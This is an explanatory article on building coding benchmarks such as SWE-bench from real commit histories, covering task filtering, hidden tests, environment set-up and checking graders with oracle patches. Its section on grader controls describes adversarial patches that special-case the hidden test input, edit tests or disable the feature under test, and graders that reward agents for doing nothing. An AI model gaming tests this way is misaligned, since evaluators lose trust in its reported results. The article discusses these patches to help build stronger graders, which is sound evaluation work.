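# Building coding benchmarks from real commit histories: oracle patches, task filtering and the effect of scale

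## What is a repository-level coding benchmark, and why build one from a project's history?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI models. In a repository-level benchmark, the model gets all the files of a software project and a description of a change to make. It has to find the right place in the code and make the change without breaking anything else. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) distinguish repository-level tasks from self-contained ones, where the prompt contains everything the model needs.

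Many of these benchmarks come out of the past. Their builders find a change that a project's developers once made, wind the project back to the moment before it, and ask a model to make the change again. The best known is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built it from 2,294 past changes to 12 popular Python projects, and the best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, managed 1.96% of them. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming. (Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers checked, so the two figures are not quite on the same ruler.)

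AI companies report these scores when they release a model. R&D World's (2026) table of system-card figures, for example, includes SWE-bench results for each of four Claude models. The scores also bear on safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company tracks such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which sets a model's safeguards by the capability level it reaches.

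### Repositories, commits and pull requests

A repository contains a software project's files and the recorded history of their changes. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved state of the project, usually with a note on who changed what and why. Because the record is complete, anyone can restore the files exactly as they stood at any earlier commit, and building a benchmark from a project's history depends on this.

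In an open-source project, a change often begins with an issue, a public message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Somebody writes a fix and submits it as a pull request (PR), a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers review and may merge. Most serious projects also have automated tests, small programs that run a piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected output. Careful developers add a new test along with a fix, so that somebody will notice if the bug returns.

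### One task, start to finish

Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a free Python toolkit for building websites. One of the Django tasks, number 11099, is a real bug that needed only a very small fix.

It began with a report on Django's own issue tracker by Robert Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. When somebody picks a username, Django compares it with a pattern, or regular expression:

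`^[\w.@+-]+$`

Here `^` matches the start of the text, the square brackets list the permitted characters (letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks), `+` means "one or more" of them, and `$` matches the end. In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django would wrongly accept "joe" followed by a line break, which looks the same as plain "joe" on a web page. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, which match only at the very start and end of the text.

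The fix that the maintainers merged is slightly different. Its author checked that `^` and `\A` behave alike in these two patterns, put `^` back, and changed only the end. Developers write such a change down as a diff, a listing of what differs between two versions of a file. This is the first half of it, without the unchanged lines that normally surround an edit:

```diff
--- a/django/contrib/auth/validators.py
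+++ b/django/contrib/auth/validators.py
@@ -7,7 +7,7 @@
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The top two lines name the file before and after the change. The line with the `@@` marks gives the location, which is seven lines starting at line 7 in both the old and new versions. A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. The second half of the diff completes the fix by making the same edit to the pattern for usernames with letters from outside the English alphabet. A diff saved in this form is also a patch, because a standard program can apply its edits to another copy of the files.

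To turn this episode into a benchmark task, the builders need five things.

| Part | What it is | In Django 11099 |
|---|---|---|
| Base commit | The state of the repository just before the historical change, where the agent starts | Django with `$` still in both patterns |
| Request | A written description of what needs to change | Grosse's report |
| Environment | A computer set-up in which the project runs, with the right versions of Python and of other libraries | One that suits a Django of that age |
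| Hidden tests | The tests that grade the agent's work | Username checks that include a name ending in a line break |
| Oracle patch | The historical change, which serves as the reference solution; also called the gold patch | The diff above, both halves |

The environment matters because a test can fail on the wrong version of Python for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. OpenAI lists this among the faults it found in the original SWE-bench.

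The tests come from the same pull request as the fix. Benchmark builders separate out the changes that add or edit tests, called the test patch, and withhold them from the model. The model receives the repository as it stood before the merge and the text of the issue (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025).

Debian's copy of Django 4.2.27, a later version, shows what the hidden tests check in this case. One test in its *test_validators.py* gives the username check a list of names it must accept, including "glenn" and "jean-marc", and a list it must reject, including "o'connell", "jean marc" with a space, and "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. At the base commit Django accepts that last name, so the test fails. After the oracle patch Django rejects it and the test passes. This is a fail-to-pass test, which provides evidence that an agent has fixed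 the bug. The same file also tests the password rules, for example that a minimum length of eight characters allows "12345678" and rejects "1234567". The username fix doesn't affect this rule, so that test passes before and after the patch. Pass-to-pass tests like this one are meant to catch an agent that fixes one thing and breaks another.

The agent resolves a task only if its change passes every required test of both kinds, and the share of tasks it resolves is its resolved rate. Its code doesn't have to match the oracle patch. An agent that followed Grosse's advice literally and put `\A` at the start of the pattern would produce a different patch from the one in Django's history, but it would still pass because both patterns accept the same names.

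A coding agent here is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands, checking the output and making edits until it signals that it has finished. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, controls how much text it receives at once, and runs its commands. One scaffold, SWE-agent, provides a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search tool, and an editor that checks each edit for obvious mistakes. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues used a simpler setup, in which a search program picked out files that seemed relevant and the model had to write its patch from those.

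Scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Brand and Denain cite results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 23% of tasks with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless, another scaffold. A published resolved rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when a leaderboard lists only the model.

### What researchers used before

HumanEval was the standard test of AI coding before SWE-bench. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 164 small, hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs and a sentence or two on what it should do, and the model writes the body. One of the easier problems is to add one to every number in a list. An answer is correct if it passes the tests, which average 7.7 per problem. Codex, the OpenAI model introduced in the same paper, solved 28.8% of the problems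 with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none.

HumanEval did establish that graders should run the code, and repository-level benchmarks rely on this. Earlier evaluations mostly compared a model's text with a reference answer, using similarity scores such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation. But very different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues showed that wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than right ones.

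HumanEval is no longer a useful measure of current models, because frontier models score 95% or more and *Vibe Coding* attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. It also tests a narrow skill. A model that can write a function from a clear description may still be unable to find the right file to change in a project of several thousand. RepoBench, RepoCoder and CrossCodeEval go further. As *E2E-SWE* (2026) describes them, they ask a model to complete a line or a function using code from other files in the project, but they still specify where the new code goes.

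The other forerunner comes from research on tools for finding and repairing bugs. Researchers need bugs to test these tools on, and for a long time they mostly inserted their own. The Siemens suite, an early example, has seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines with faults inserted by hand. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) instead collected 357 real bugs from the version histories of five open-source Java programs. For each bug, it includes a faulty version of the program, a fixed version, and at least one test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. SWE-bench used the same kind of test, called a fail-to-pass test, nine years later.

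Developers often include tidying or a new feature in the same commit as a bug fix. Just and colleagues read the diffs themselves and removed unrelated changes where necessary, so that the two stored versions differ only by the fix. Later, much larger collections could not be this strict.

Researchers soon used the collection to study automatic program repair, in which a tool tries to produce a fix without human help. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) gives the reasons for choosing it: the bugs are real, the programs are large, and each bug has tests that encode the correct behaviour. In this work, the failing test is the problem statement, and the tool looks for a change that makes it pass. SWE-bench instead hides the tests and gives the model the issue, so the model has to work out the correct behaviour from a user's complaint.

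### Why history appealed

Part of the attraction was that the problems were real. A user ran into the username bug and reported it. A past change also shows that the problem can be solved, which is uncertain for an invented one. Django's developers found a solution and the maintainers accepted it. The tests already exist too, which saves a benchmark builder a lot of work, because writing tests that reject wrong answers and accept right ones is slow and takes skill.

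A project's history can also supply more tasks than people can easily write by hand. The 12 projects behind SWE-bench supplied around 90,000 pull requests, which Jimenez and colleagues filtered down to 2,294 tasks with a largely automatic pipeline. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 problems by hand. Projects also keep changing, so builders can in principle refresh a benchmark with tasks from after a model's training date.

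A benchmark built from public history risks testing models on problems whose solutions were in their training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid this, because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source repositories, and GitHub was full of solutions to existing problems. They mention more than ten public repositories of answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. OpenAI found an example of the risk in Django 11099, a task taken from public history, when it got Google's Gemini 3 Flash to recite the fix from the task's number alone.

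### Three things "scale" can mean

People call these benchmarks large, or larger than the last one, and they may have any of three quantities in mind.

Change size is how much code the oracle patch alters. The Django 11099 patch changes four lines in one file, counting both removed and added lines. It edits no functions, because the patterns it changes sit outside any function. The average SWE-bench patch edits 32.8 lines, 3 functions and 1.7 files. The distribution has a long tail, and the largest patch edits 5,888 lines.

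Repository size is the amount of code in the project at the base commit. In SWE-bench, the average is about 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, excluding tests. Django 4.2.27 has 334,817 lines of Python, according to Debian's listing. The username task therefore requires a tiny change in a large repository, and a benchmark full of such tasks would be "large-scale" only in repository size.

Luck affects scores less on a benchmark with more tasks, though the tasks are not necessarily harder. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80%, and treat the tasks as independent draws. The typical chance error is then about 3.1 percentage points on a benchmark the size of HumanEval, 1.8 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and 0.8 points on the full SWE-bench set of 2,294. A one-point lead on Verified could therefore easily be due to chance. The real error is probably somewhat larger because the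 tasks are not independent. Django accounts for 46% of Verified, and an agent that happens to know Django well has an advantage on all of those tasks.

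## How does a merged change become a task?

The Django username fix is one of the 2,294 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues kept from 93,139 pull requests, or about 2.5%. Some of the filters check only text and file names, which takes little effort. The others require installing and running each project as it was years ago, which is most of the work of building these benchmarks.

### Choosing the candidates

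Jimenez and colleagues started from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, checked their licences, and ended up with 12 well-known projects, including Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Popular projects tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors, so their history is easier to use.

A pull request becomes a candidate task if the maintainers merged it, it resolves an issue, and it edits at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggests that the developer also wrote a test for the fix. A script detects whether a pull request resolves an issue by scanning its title, description and commit messages for phrases like "fixes #24". Of the 93,139 pull requests, 11,407 (12%) qualify.

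A diff has one block per file, so the script can then split the candidate's diff mechanically. Blocks for files with a testing word in the path form the test patch, and all other blocks form the oracle patch. For the username fix, the edit to *test_validators.py* goes into the test patch and the edit to *validators.py* into the oracle patch. The rule works less well in languages where developers can write tests inside the production file. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection in 20 languages, uses a language model to flag tasks with such tests.

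The request comes from the title and text of the linked issue or issues. Comments under an issue count only if they predate the pull request's first commit, because later ones may contain the solution. Every pull request records its base commit, the commit it starts from. Jimenez and colleagues also made their own copy of each repository in case a project later rewrote or deleted part of its history.

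### Running the tests twice

So far nothing shows that a candidate's tests have anything to do with its fix. The pipeline checks this by running them with and without the oracle patch:

1. Restore the repository to the base commit.
2. Install the project.
3. Apply the test patch.
4. Run the test files that the test patch touches, and save the log.
5. Apply the oracle patch.
6. Run the same test files again, and save a second log.

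For Django 11099, the test for a username ending in a line break fails in step 4 and passes in step 6. A candidate drops out if any step can't be completed, for instance because the old version of the project won't install. It also drops out if no test goes from failing to passing, because its tests then can't distinguish a fixed project from a broken one.

The pipeline also discards a candidate if the first log contains an ImportError or an AttributeError, which Python usually raises when code refers to a name that doesn't exist. These errors often mean that the tests call a function the developer created as part of the fix. Someone who had read only the issue couldn't guess the function's name, so even a correct solution would fail.

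Only 2,294 of the 11,407 candidates get through, which is 20%. Jimenez and colleagues write that the six steps generally remove half of the candidates, so the checks on the logs presumably remove most of the others. The losses are very uneven across projects:

| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | Tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 5.0% |
| matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 1.1% |
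| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 1.5% |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 3.2% |
| pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 | 0.5% |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 2.5% |

Django and matplotlib had almost the same number of pull requests, but Django supplies more than four times as many SWE-bench tasks. Its developers link more of their pull requests to issues and tests, and more of the resulting candidate tasks run. Django's large share of the benchmark is therefore partly a result of the filters.

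### The pass rule

The two logs also determine how to grade an agent. Write $B$ for the repository at the base commit, $T$ for the test patch, $O$ for the oracle patch and $A$ for the agent's patch. The fail-to-pass tests $F$ and the pass-to-pass tests $P$ are

$$F = \{t : t \text{ fails on } B+T \text{ and passes on } B+T+O\}$$

$$P = \{t : t \text{ passes on } B+T \text{ and passes on } B+T+O\}$$

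and the result $r$ for one task is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every } t \in F \cup P \text{ passes on } B+T+A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The resolved rate is the average of $r$ over all tasks, as also defined in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Tests that fail in both logs don't count, and neither do tests that the oracle patch breaks. A test missing from the agent's log counts as a failure. If the agent's patch won't apply, the grader tries to repair its line numbers. If that doesn't work, the task scores zero.

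The rule gives no partial credit. A SWE-bench task has 121 tests on average, and an agent that passes 120 of 121 gets the same score as one that changes nothing. In 60% of tasks, the set $F$ contains a single fail-to-pass test, while the median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51. One test therefore often determines whether the agent has fixed the bug, and the others check that it broke nothing else.

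The pipeline runs only the test files that the test patch changes, so an agent can break code that those files don't test and still pass the task. Badertdinov and colleagues run the project's full test suite instead, which catches more of this damage but takes more computing time.

### Why the environment is the bottleneck

A short script can do almost everything in the list above except step 2, preparing the environments. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) say in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that this is widely recognised as the most labour-intensive part of building these datasets. Setting up the environments for SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks, took more than 200 hours. For Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, 68 expert annotators took about a year to set up and check 1,632 tasks.

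Much of the trouble comes from libraries that have changed since the commit. A project relies on dozens of them, and its list of requirements often gives their names without exact versions. The standard Python installer then fetches the newest version of each, and code from 2019 may not work with a library from 2025. Zhang and colleagues put a proxy between the installer and the public package index. The proxy offers only versions that existed at the date of the base commit.

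Other problems have no such general fix. Badertdinov and colleagues list the wrong version of a compiler or language, missing system libraries, and packages in private registries that need a password. In compiled languages such as C++, the test script must also rebuild the project, because applying a patch changes the source code but not the program already built from it. Otherwise, the second run tests the old program and the oracle patch appears to do nothing.

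Jimenez and colleagues built one environment by hand for each release of each project, working out the Python version, libraries and installation command from the project's documentation. A separate environment for each task is the most reliable choice, but it would have taken an enormous amount of work. A single environment made for a project's latest version usually doesn't suit its older versions. SWE-bench now has a separate Docker image for each task, according to its website. Each image is a saved copy of the complete set-up, which another machine can start without reinstalling anything.

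Even with a working installation, the test logs need interpreting. Testing tools print results in different formats, and the format can change between versions of the same tool. SWE-bench therefore needs a parser for each project to turn its logs into lists of passed and failed tests.

### Handing the set-up to agents

Since 2025, benchmark builders have mostly used language models to set up the environments in which a project's tests run. Zhang and colleagues' tool, RepoLaunch, looks for installation instructions, picks a base image with a suitable version of Python, installs the project, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. A second agent checks the result. The tool produced 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues opened since the start of 2024.

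*SWE-Factory* (2025) divides the work among four agents. The first explores the repository and collects installation instructions, the second writes the Dockerfile, and the third writes a script that runs the relevant tests. The fourth applies the oracle patch and runs the script, assuming that the developers' own fix must pass in any correct environment. If the tests fail, this agent sends the errors to whichever of the others seems responsible, for up to five rounds. The system also stores every working set-up, so the next issue from the same project can start from the Dockerfile for a nearby version.

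*SWE-Factory* checks the test program's exit code instead of parsing logs. The code is zero if every test passed and non-zero otherwise. The script prints it after a fixed marker, and a candidate is valid if the code is non-zero before the oracle patch and zero after it. Compared with researchers' own reading of the logs, the method had an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 would mean no missed and no false detections. Because one code covers the whole run, a single unrelated test in the same files that was already broken keeps the code non-zero after the fix, and the pipeline rejects the task.

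The trial used 671 issues from 12 projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, the system produced 337 valid tasks (50%), taking 26 minutes and about $0.05 in model fees per issue. Since half of the issues yielded no valid task, each valid task cost about $0.09. The agents delivered environments as successful for 435 issues, but in 98 of those the researchers found no proper change from failing to passing.

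Badertdinov and colleagues applied the idea to public GitHub activity as a whole, mainly to produce training material for agents:

| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Change tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also link to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| In repositories that look worth the effort | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Run, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
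| Clear request, in the view of three language models | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three repeated runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 900 becomes a task. Here too, most of the loss among serious candidates comes from the environment, with 93% of them dropping out between the fourth and fifth rows. The agent gets one attempt per repository to build an environment for the latest candidate, and it succeeds in only about 20% of repositories. The pipeline then reuses that environment for all the older candidates. This reuse is close to the one-environment-per-project option that Jimenez and colleagues rejected as too coarse, and it probably explains some of the loss.

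More attempts at each installation would help a lot. In a test on 103 tasks in ten languages, the best version of the agent matched a hand-built environment 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. A simpler program, which asked a model for installation commands in a fixed sequence, improved only from 12% to 16%. Badertdinov and colleagues still chose a single attempt, because trying a new repository yields more tasks per dollar than retrying an old one. Model fees were about $0.09 per repository, or $1,900 in total. Building the images took some 26,400 machine-hours, and the finished ones occupy 26 terabytes, so computing and storage are now more of a bottleneck than people's time.

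### When a failed build is a good sign

The pipelines above have trouble with new features. A test for a new feature nearly always calls code that doesn't exist yet. In a compiled language, one call to a missing function can stop the whole test suite from building, so the run before the oracle patch produces an error instead of test results. A pipeline that requires results from both runs discards the candidate.

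*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) compares three states of the repository instead of two. The base state is the project before the pull request, the "before" state adds only the test patch, and the "after" state has the whole pull request. If adding the tests breaks the build because they refer to something missing, the pipeline treats this as evidence that the feature was absent and labels the task a feature request. The new tests that pass in the "after" state become the fail-to-pass tests. In a sample of 488 tasks, 38.5% of the linked issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench.

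This brings back the problem that led Jimenez and colleagues to discard tests with unknown names, since an agent still can't guess what the developers called their new function. In *SWE-Bench++*, a language model compares the issue with the tests. If the tests need a name that the issue doesn't mention, the pipeline adds the function's name and inputs to the request as a hint. This makes the task much fairer, though also a bit easier, because the agent is given details that the original developer had to decide.

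The rest of the pipeline resembles the others, with two improvements. The model fills in the blanks of a Docker recipe that people wrote and checked, whereas earlier tools had the model write the installation commands itself. On the same 2,377 Python pull requests, this produced 2.37 times as many working environments as SetUpAgent, an earlier tool. When a project's logs have an unusual format, a model writes a parser for them. The pipeline then tests the parser by breaking an assertion in the code and checking that the parser reports a failure.

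Of 137,048 pull requests, 28,513 got a working environment and readable logs, and 11,133 passed the final quality checks. The success rate was 41% for Python and Go, 27% for Java, 19% for Rust, and around 10% for C, C++ and C#. Automation has made many languages much easier to cover, but such benchmarks still favor projects that are easy to install.

### Mining commits instead

Requiring a linked issue excludes most pull requests that change tests. Badertdinov and colleagues' collection has 8.6 million such pull requests, and fewer than one in ten link to an issue. Developers improve a lot of code that nobody has complained about, and some projects rarely use issues. A builder can find those changes by going through the commits directly. But commits don't come with a description of a problem and often don't include a new test, so the builder needs another way to tell whether a change worked.

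*CppPerf* (Ho, Etemadi and Su, 2026) collects commits that make C++ programs faster. It excludes every commit that touches a test file, which is the opposite of SWE-bench's filter. A faster program should do what the slow one did, so the same tests should pass on both versions. The researchers scanned 65,942 commits, of which 25,715 met basic conditions on date, number of files and file type. Small language models then read the commit messages, and sometimes the diffs, and picked out 1,120 commits that seemed to be about speed. Of these, 493 built and passed their tests in both versions. The researchers read those 493 themselves and kept 347.

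In a sample of 405 commits, the classifier found only 13 of the 31 that were about speed, but just 2 of the 15 it flagged were wrong. This suits a benchmark, because missing a commit does little harm, while including a wrong one adds noise to every score.

Measuring the speed-up was much harder. The pipeline runs each test 31 times on both versions, discards the first run as a warm-up, and checks for a statistically significant improvement of at least 5%. Only 35 of the 347 commits have an existing test that shows one. For the other 312, either the tests never run the code that got faster, or the gain is too small to distinguish from normal variation in running time. A grader can use the tests for those tasks to check that an agent's patch is harmless, but not that it made the code faster. In a trial of the agent OpenHands, Ho and colleagues had to compare every patch with the oracle patch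 by hand.

*TestEvo-Bench* finds its signal in the tests themselves. Wang, Wang and Nie (2026), in *TestEvo-Bench*, went through 152 Java projects and compared adjacent commits. Both had to build and pass their tests. Where the code and its tests changed together, the pipeline ran the old and new tests on the old and new code, and used the results to sort the pairs into two kinds of task:

| Run | Agent must write a new test | Agent must update an old test |
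|---|---|---|
| Old test on old code | There is no old test | Passes |
| Old test on new code | There is no old test | Fails or won't compile |
| New test on new code | Passes | Passes |
| New test on old code | Fails | Not required |

One of the tasks comes from jCasbin, a Java library with a function that checks text for the expression `eval(...)`. The old version accepted the text only if it consisted entirely of the expression, while the new one finds the expression anywhere in the text. The developers added a test that uses a longer text containing the expression, so it passes on the new code and fails on the old. An agent given this task has to write a test that does the same, but it doesn't have to be the same test.

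The pipeline started with 59,950 candidate changes and kept 746 tasks for writing tests and 509 for updating them. This yield of about 2% is close to SWE-bench's. The best agents succeeded on 77.5% of the writing tasks and 74.6% of the updating tasks. No task needs an issue, because the agent's job is to write the tests and the developers' code change can serve as the request. A benchmark that asks for the code change itself can't show it to the agent, so it needs another source for the request.

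### When a model writes the request

A task's instructions can come from the developer's own description of the change. Ho and colleagues gave OpenHands the commit message, the issue if there was one, and a list of the files to change. But developers usually write commit messages after finding the solution, so the messages tend to describe it. A hypothetical message such as "cache the parsed header" leaves the agent only to implement the idea, when coming up with it may have been the difficult part.

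Another way is to have a language model write the request. Badertdinov and colleagues did this to add more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, reusing environments that already worked. The model receives the developers' description of the pull request and the oracle patch, and writes a problem statement. Because the model has seen the patch, its problem statement can reveal the solution. For the username fix, the statement might say that both patterns should end in `\Z`, and the agent would only have to make that edit.

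To find out how often this happens, Badertdinov and colleagues generated requests for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks already have carefully written requirements, and used a language model to compare the two versions. Of the generated requests, 77% were clean, 23% contained some implementation detail that the reference didn't, and 2.4% stated the solution outright. The comparison probably understates the problem, because the reference requests list requirements and function names, so a generated one could reveal a lot and still count as clean. Badertdinov and colleagues release the tasks with generated requests as lower-confidence training material, separate from the main set.

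Users usually write an issue before anyone has found the cause of the bug, so an agent working from it has to get from the symptom to the cause on its own. A request that a model derives from the patch starts from the cause, even when it doesn't mention the fix. This difference is harder to measure than leakage. Some real issues also name the cause. Grosse's report did, so Django 11099 requires very little diagnosis. But Grosse had worked out the cause from the program's behaviour, and many users who report a bug can only describe what went wrong.

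## What does the oracle patch prove, and what does it not?

An agent is never shown the oracle patch, and the grader doesn't compare the agent's code with it. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a benchmark of 113 newly written tasks, includes reference solutions only so that reviewers can check them, and doesn't use them in grading. The oracle patch has a larger role in a benchmark built from a project's history.

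At minimum, the oracle patch shows that some change passes the tests. This doesn't guarantee that the task can be solved from the request alone, because the developers who wrote the patch may have known things that the request leaves out, such as what the maintainers had agreed in an earlier discussion.

The oracle patch is also used to sort the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Both groups contain only tests that pass with the patch applied, so the patch gets full marks by construction. If a developer's fix introduces a new bug that an existing test would catch, the grader ignores that test, so an agent gets the same score whether it repeats the bug or avoids it.

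Builders also use the oracle patch to check that the grader works. Many researchers treat the patch's size as a sign of how much work a task takes. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests agents on realistic user requests, uses it this way.

### Checking the grader with known answers

To calibrate a grader, builders run it on patches whose correct score they already know. At a minimum, the oracle patch must score full marks and the untouched repository zero. If the oracle patch fails, a correct solution from an agent would probably fail too. If the untouched repository scores points, an agent could earn points without changing anything.

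The zero check is worth running, even if it seems obvious, because some graders fail it. *Veritas* (2026) describes an example from outside coding, a benchmark where agents handle requests by changing a database. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, presumably because the agent should refuse the request. On 23 of these, the grader checks nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

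SWE-bench tasks meet both conditions on the day they are built, because every task has at least one test that fails without the oracle patch. Partial credit makes it harder to guarantee that an agent that does nothing scores zero. For example, if a SWE-bench task had one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the grader gave equal credit for each, that agent would score 98%.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks written by engineers and awards partial credit. Each grader has a list of weighted criteria, all of which must fail on the untouched repository. Some tasks also require the project's own tests to keep passing. That requirement carries no weight, but an agent that violates it scores zero on the whole task.

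They also grade an inert change, which edits only a comment. This catches a grader that rewards any edit at all, for instance one that only checks whether a certain file has changed. The system refuses to build a task unless all three results are right. Nearly half of the tasks come with further control patches:

| Patch given to the grader | Tasks that include it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
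| Oracle patch | 100 | Full marks, on every criterion |
| Untouched repository | 100 | Zero, on every criterion |
| Change to a comment only | 100 | Zero, on every criterion |
| A different correct solution | 35 | Pass |
| Adversarial patch, which tries to cheat | 30 | Fail |
| Lazy or empty patch | 42 | Low score |

Such controls would be easy to write for the Django username fix. Grosse's version, with `\A` at the start of the pattern, is a different correct solution. A lazy patch would fix only one of the two patterns. An adversarial patch could reject the exact name in the hidden test, "trailingnewline" plus a line break, but still accept every other name that ends in a line break. Some adversarial patches in ExpertCrowd-SWE edit the tests or switch off the feature under test.

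These extra controls matter because a grader can accept the oracle patch and reject the untouched repository, yet still misjudge many other patches. In the benchmark with the airline tasks, *Veritas* found 33 tasks on which the grader rejects an agent that does nothing, but accepts at least one patch or action that is nearly right. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated plausible but wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents.

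A grader can also be too strict, and the oracle patch can't reveal this either, since the tests came with it. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests that would reject a reasonable correct fix, and has a language model loosen them. Calibration guards against loosening them too far. A loosened test suite counts as valid only if the oracle patch still passes, at least one test still fails on the unfixed repository, and the agents' patches that passed before still pass.

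### When the oracle patch fails

Task writers don't always run their own solutions. The most common reason Vrdoljak and colleagues recorded for rejecting submitted tasks was an untested reference solution, with four cases.

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, independently ran the check within days of DeepSWE's release in May 2026. The check applies each reference solution and runs that task's grader, so it requires no AI model. Checking the whole set took less than an hour on one rented machine and cost less than a dollar.

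In the first run, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim suspected the set-up, because one shared fault was much more likely than 113 separate defects, and found that the machine lacked a Docker component that the grading software needs. Every task had stopped before its tests began. With the component installed, four reference solutions still failed, and failed again when Kim reran each alone.

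Kim couldn't tell whether these four tasks are broken, have flaky tests (tests that can pass or fail on the same code), or were affected by a change in the environment since the build. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a June revision, corrected library versions that had drifted and removed flaky tests on some tasks, possibly including these. Four tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark. Such faults lower every model's score by a similar amount, so they distort the absolute scores more than the ranking.

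The same check is useful to anyone who runs an existing benchmark on their own equipment. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that 23 of 50 oracle patches failed when run through a home-made grader for SWE-bench. On seven tasks, the test names generated by the testing tool didn't match the ones SWE-bench had on record. The grader also couldn't run the tests of Django and SymPy, because it supported only one testing tool. Without the check, all of these would have looked like failures of the models. The researchers replaced the tasks that their grader couldn't handle until they had a set of 55 on which every oracle patch passed.

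The oracle patch can fail even in a benchmark's official environment. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports two tasks in the first version of SWE-bench Pro on which the oracle patch failed in every run. The logs contain network errors, so the tests may depend on an outside service. On five other tasks, the oracle patch failed when the researchers used the option to disable network access. The second version of SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2026, has 642 tasks instead of 731, and its developers report that the oracle patch resolves all 642.

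### Why a historical patch is an impure reference

A developer's change usually includes more than what was requested. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in a bug-fixing commit contribute to the fix. Much of the rest is tests and documentation, but in production code, most of the changed lines belong to the fix.

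SWE-bench's rule for splitting a diff moves the tests out of the oracle patch but leaves in documentation and generated files, such as lock files. A lock file records the exact version of every library a project uses, and adding one library can change hundreds of its lines. An agent can usually fix the bug without touching the documentation, and if it needs the new library, a single command will rewrite the lock file. But all these lines count towards the size of the reference solution.

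Developers also mix several purposes in one commit, which researchers call a tangled or composite commit. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that put the share of such commits at 11% to 40%. One commit in Pulumi, a tool for managing cloud computers, combines bug fixes, new features and support updates in 131 places across 24 files. Small commits can be tangled too. In shadow-maint, one commit removes `const` from a variable declaration to stop a compiler warning and also corrects a call to the wrong function. Both edits involve the same variable, so a program that groups edits by their connections in the code would treat them as one.

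*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often patches contain refactoring, which is restructuring code without changing what it does, in the 128 Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench. None of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring, but 47 of the 128 oracle patches (37%) contained some. Most often, the developers had moved part of a long function into a new function. Agents refactored less often, in 21% of 3,691 patches, but those patches came from models of 2024 and 2025, and current models may behave differently. Some of the developers' refactoring was probably necessary for the fix, so at most 37% of these oracle patches contain refactoring that an agent could skip.

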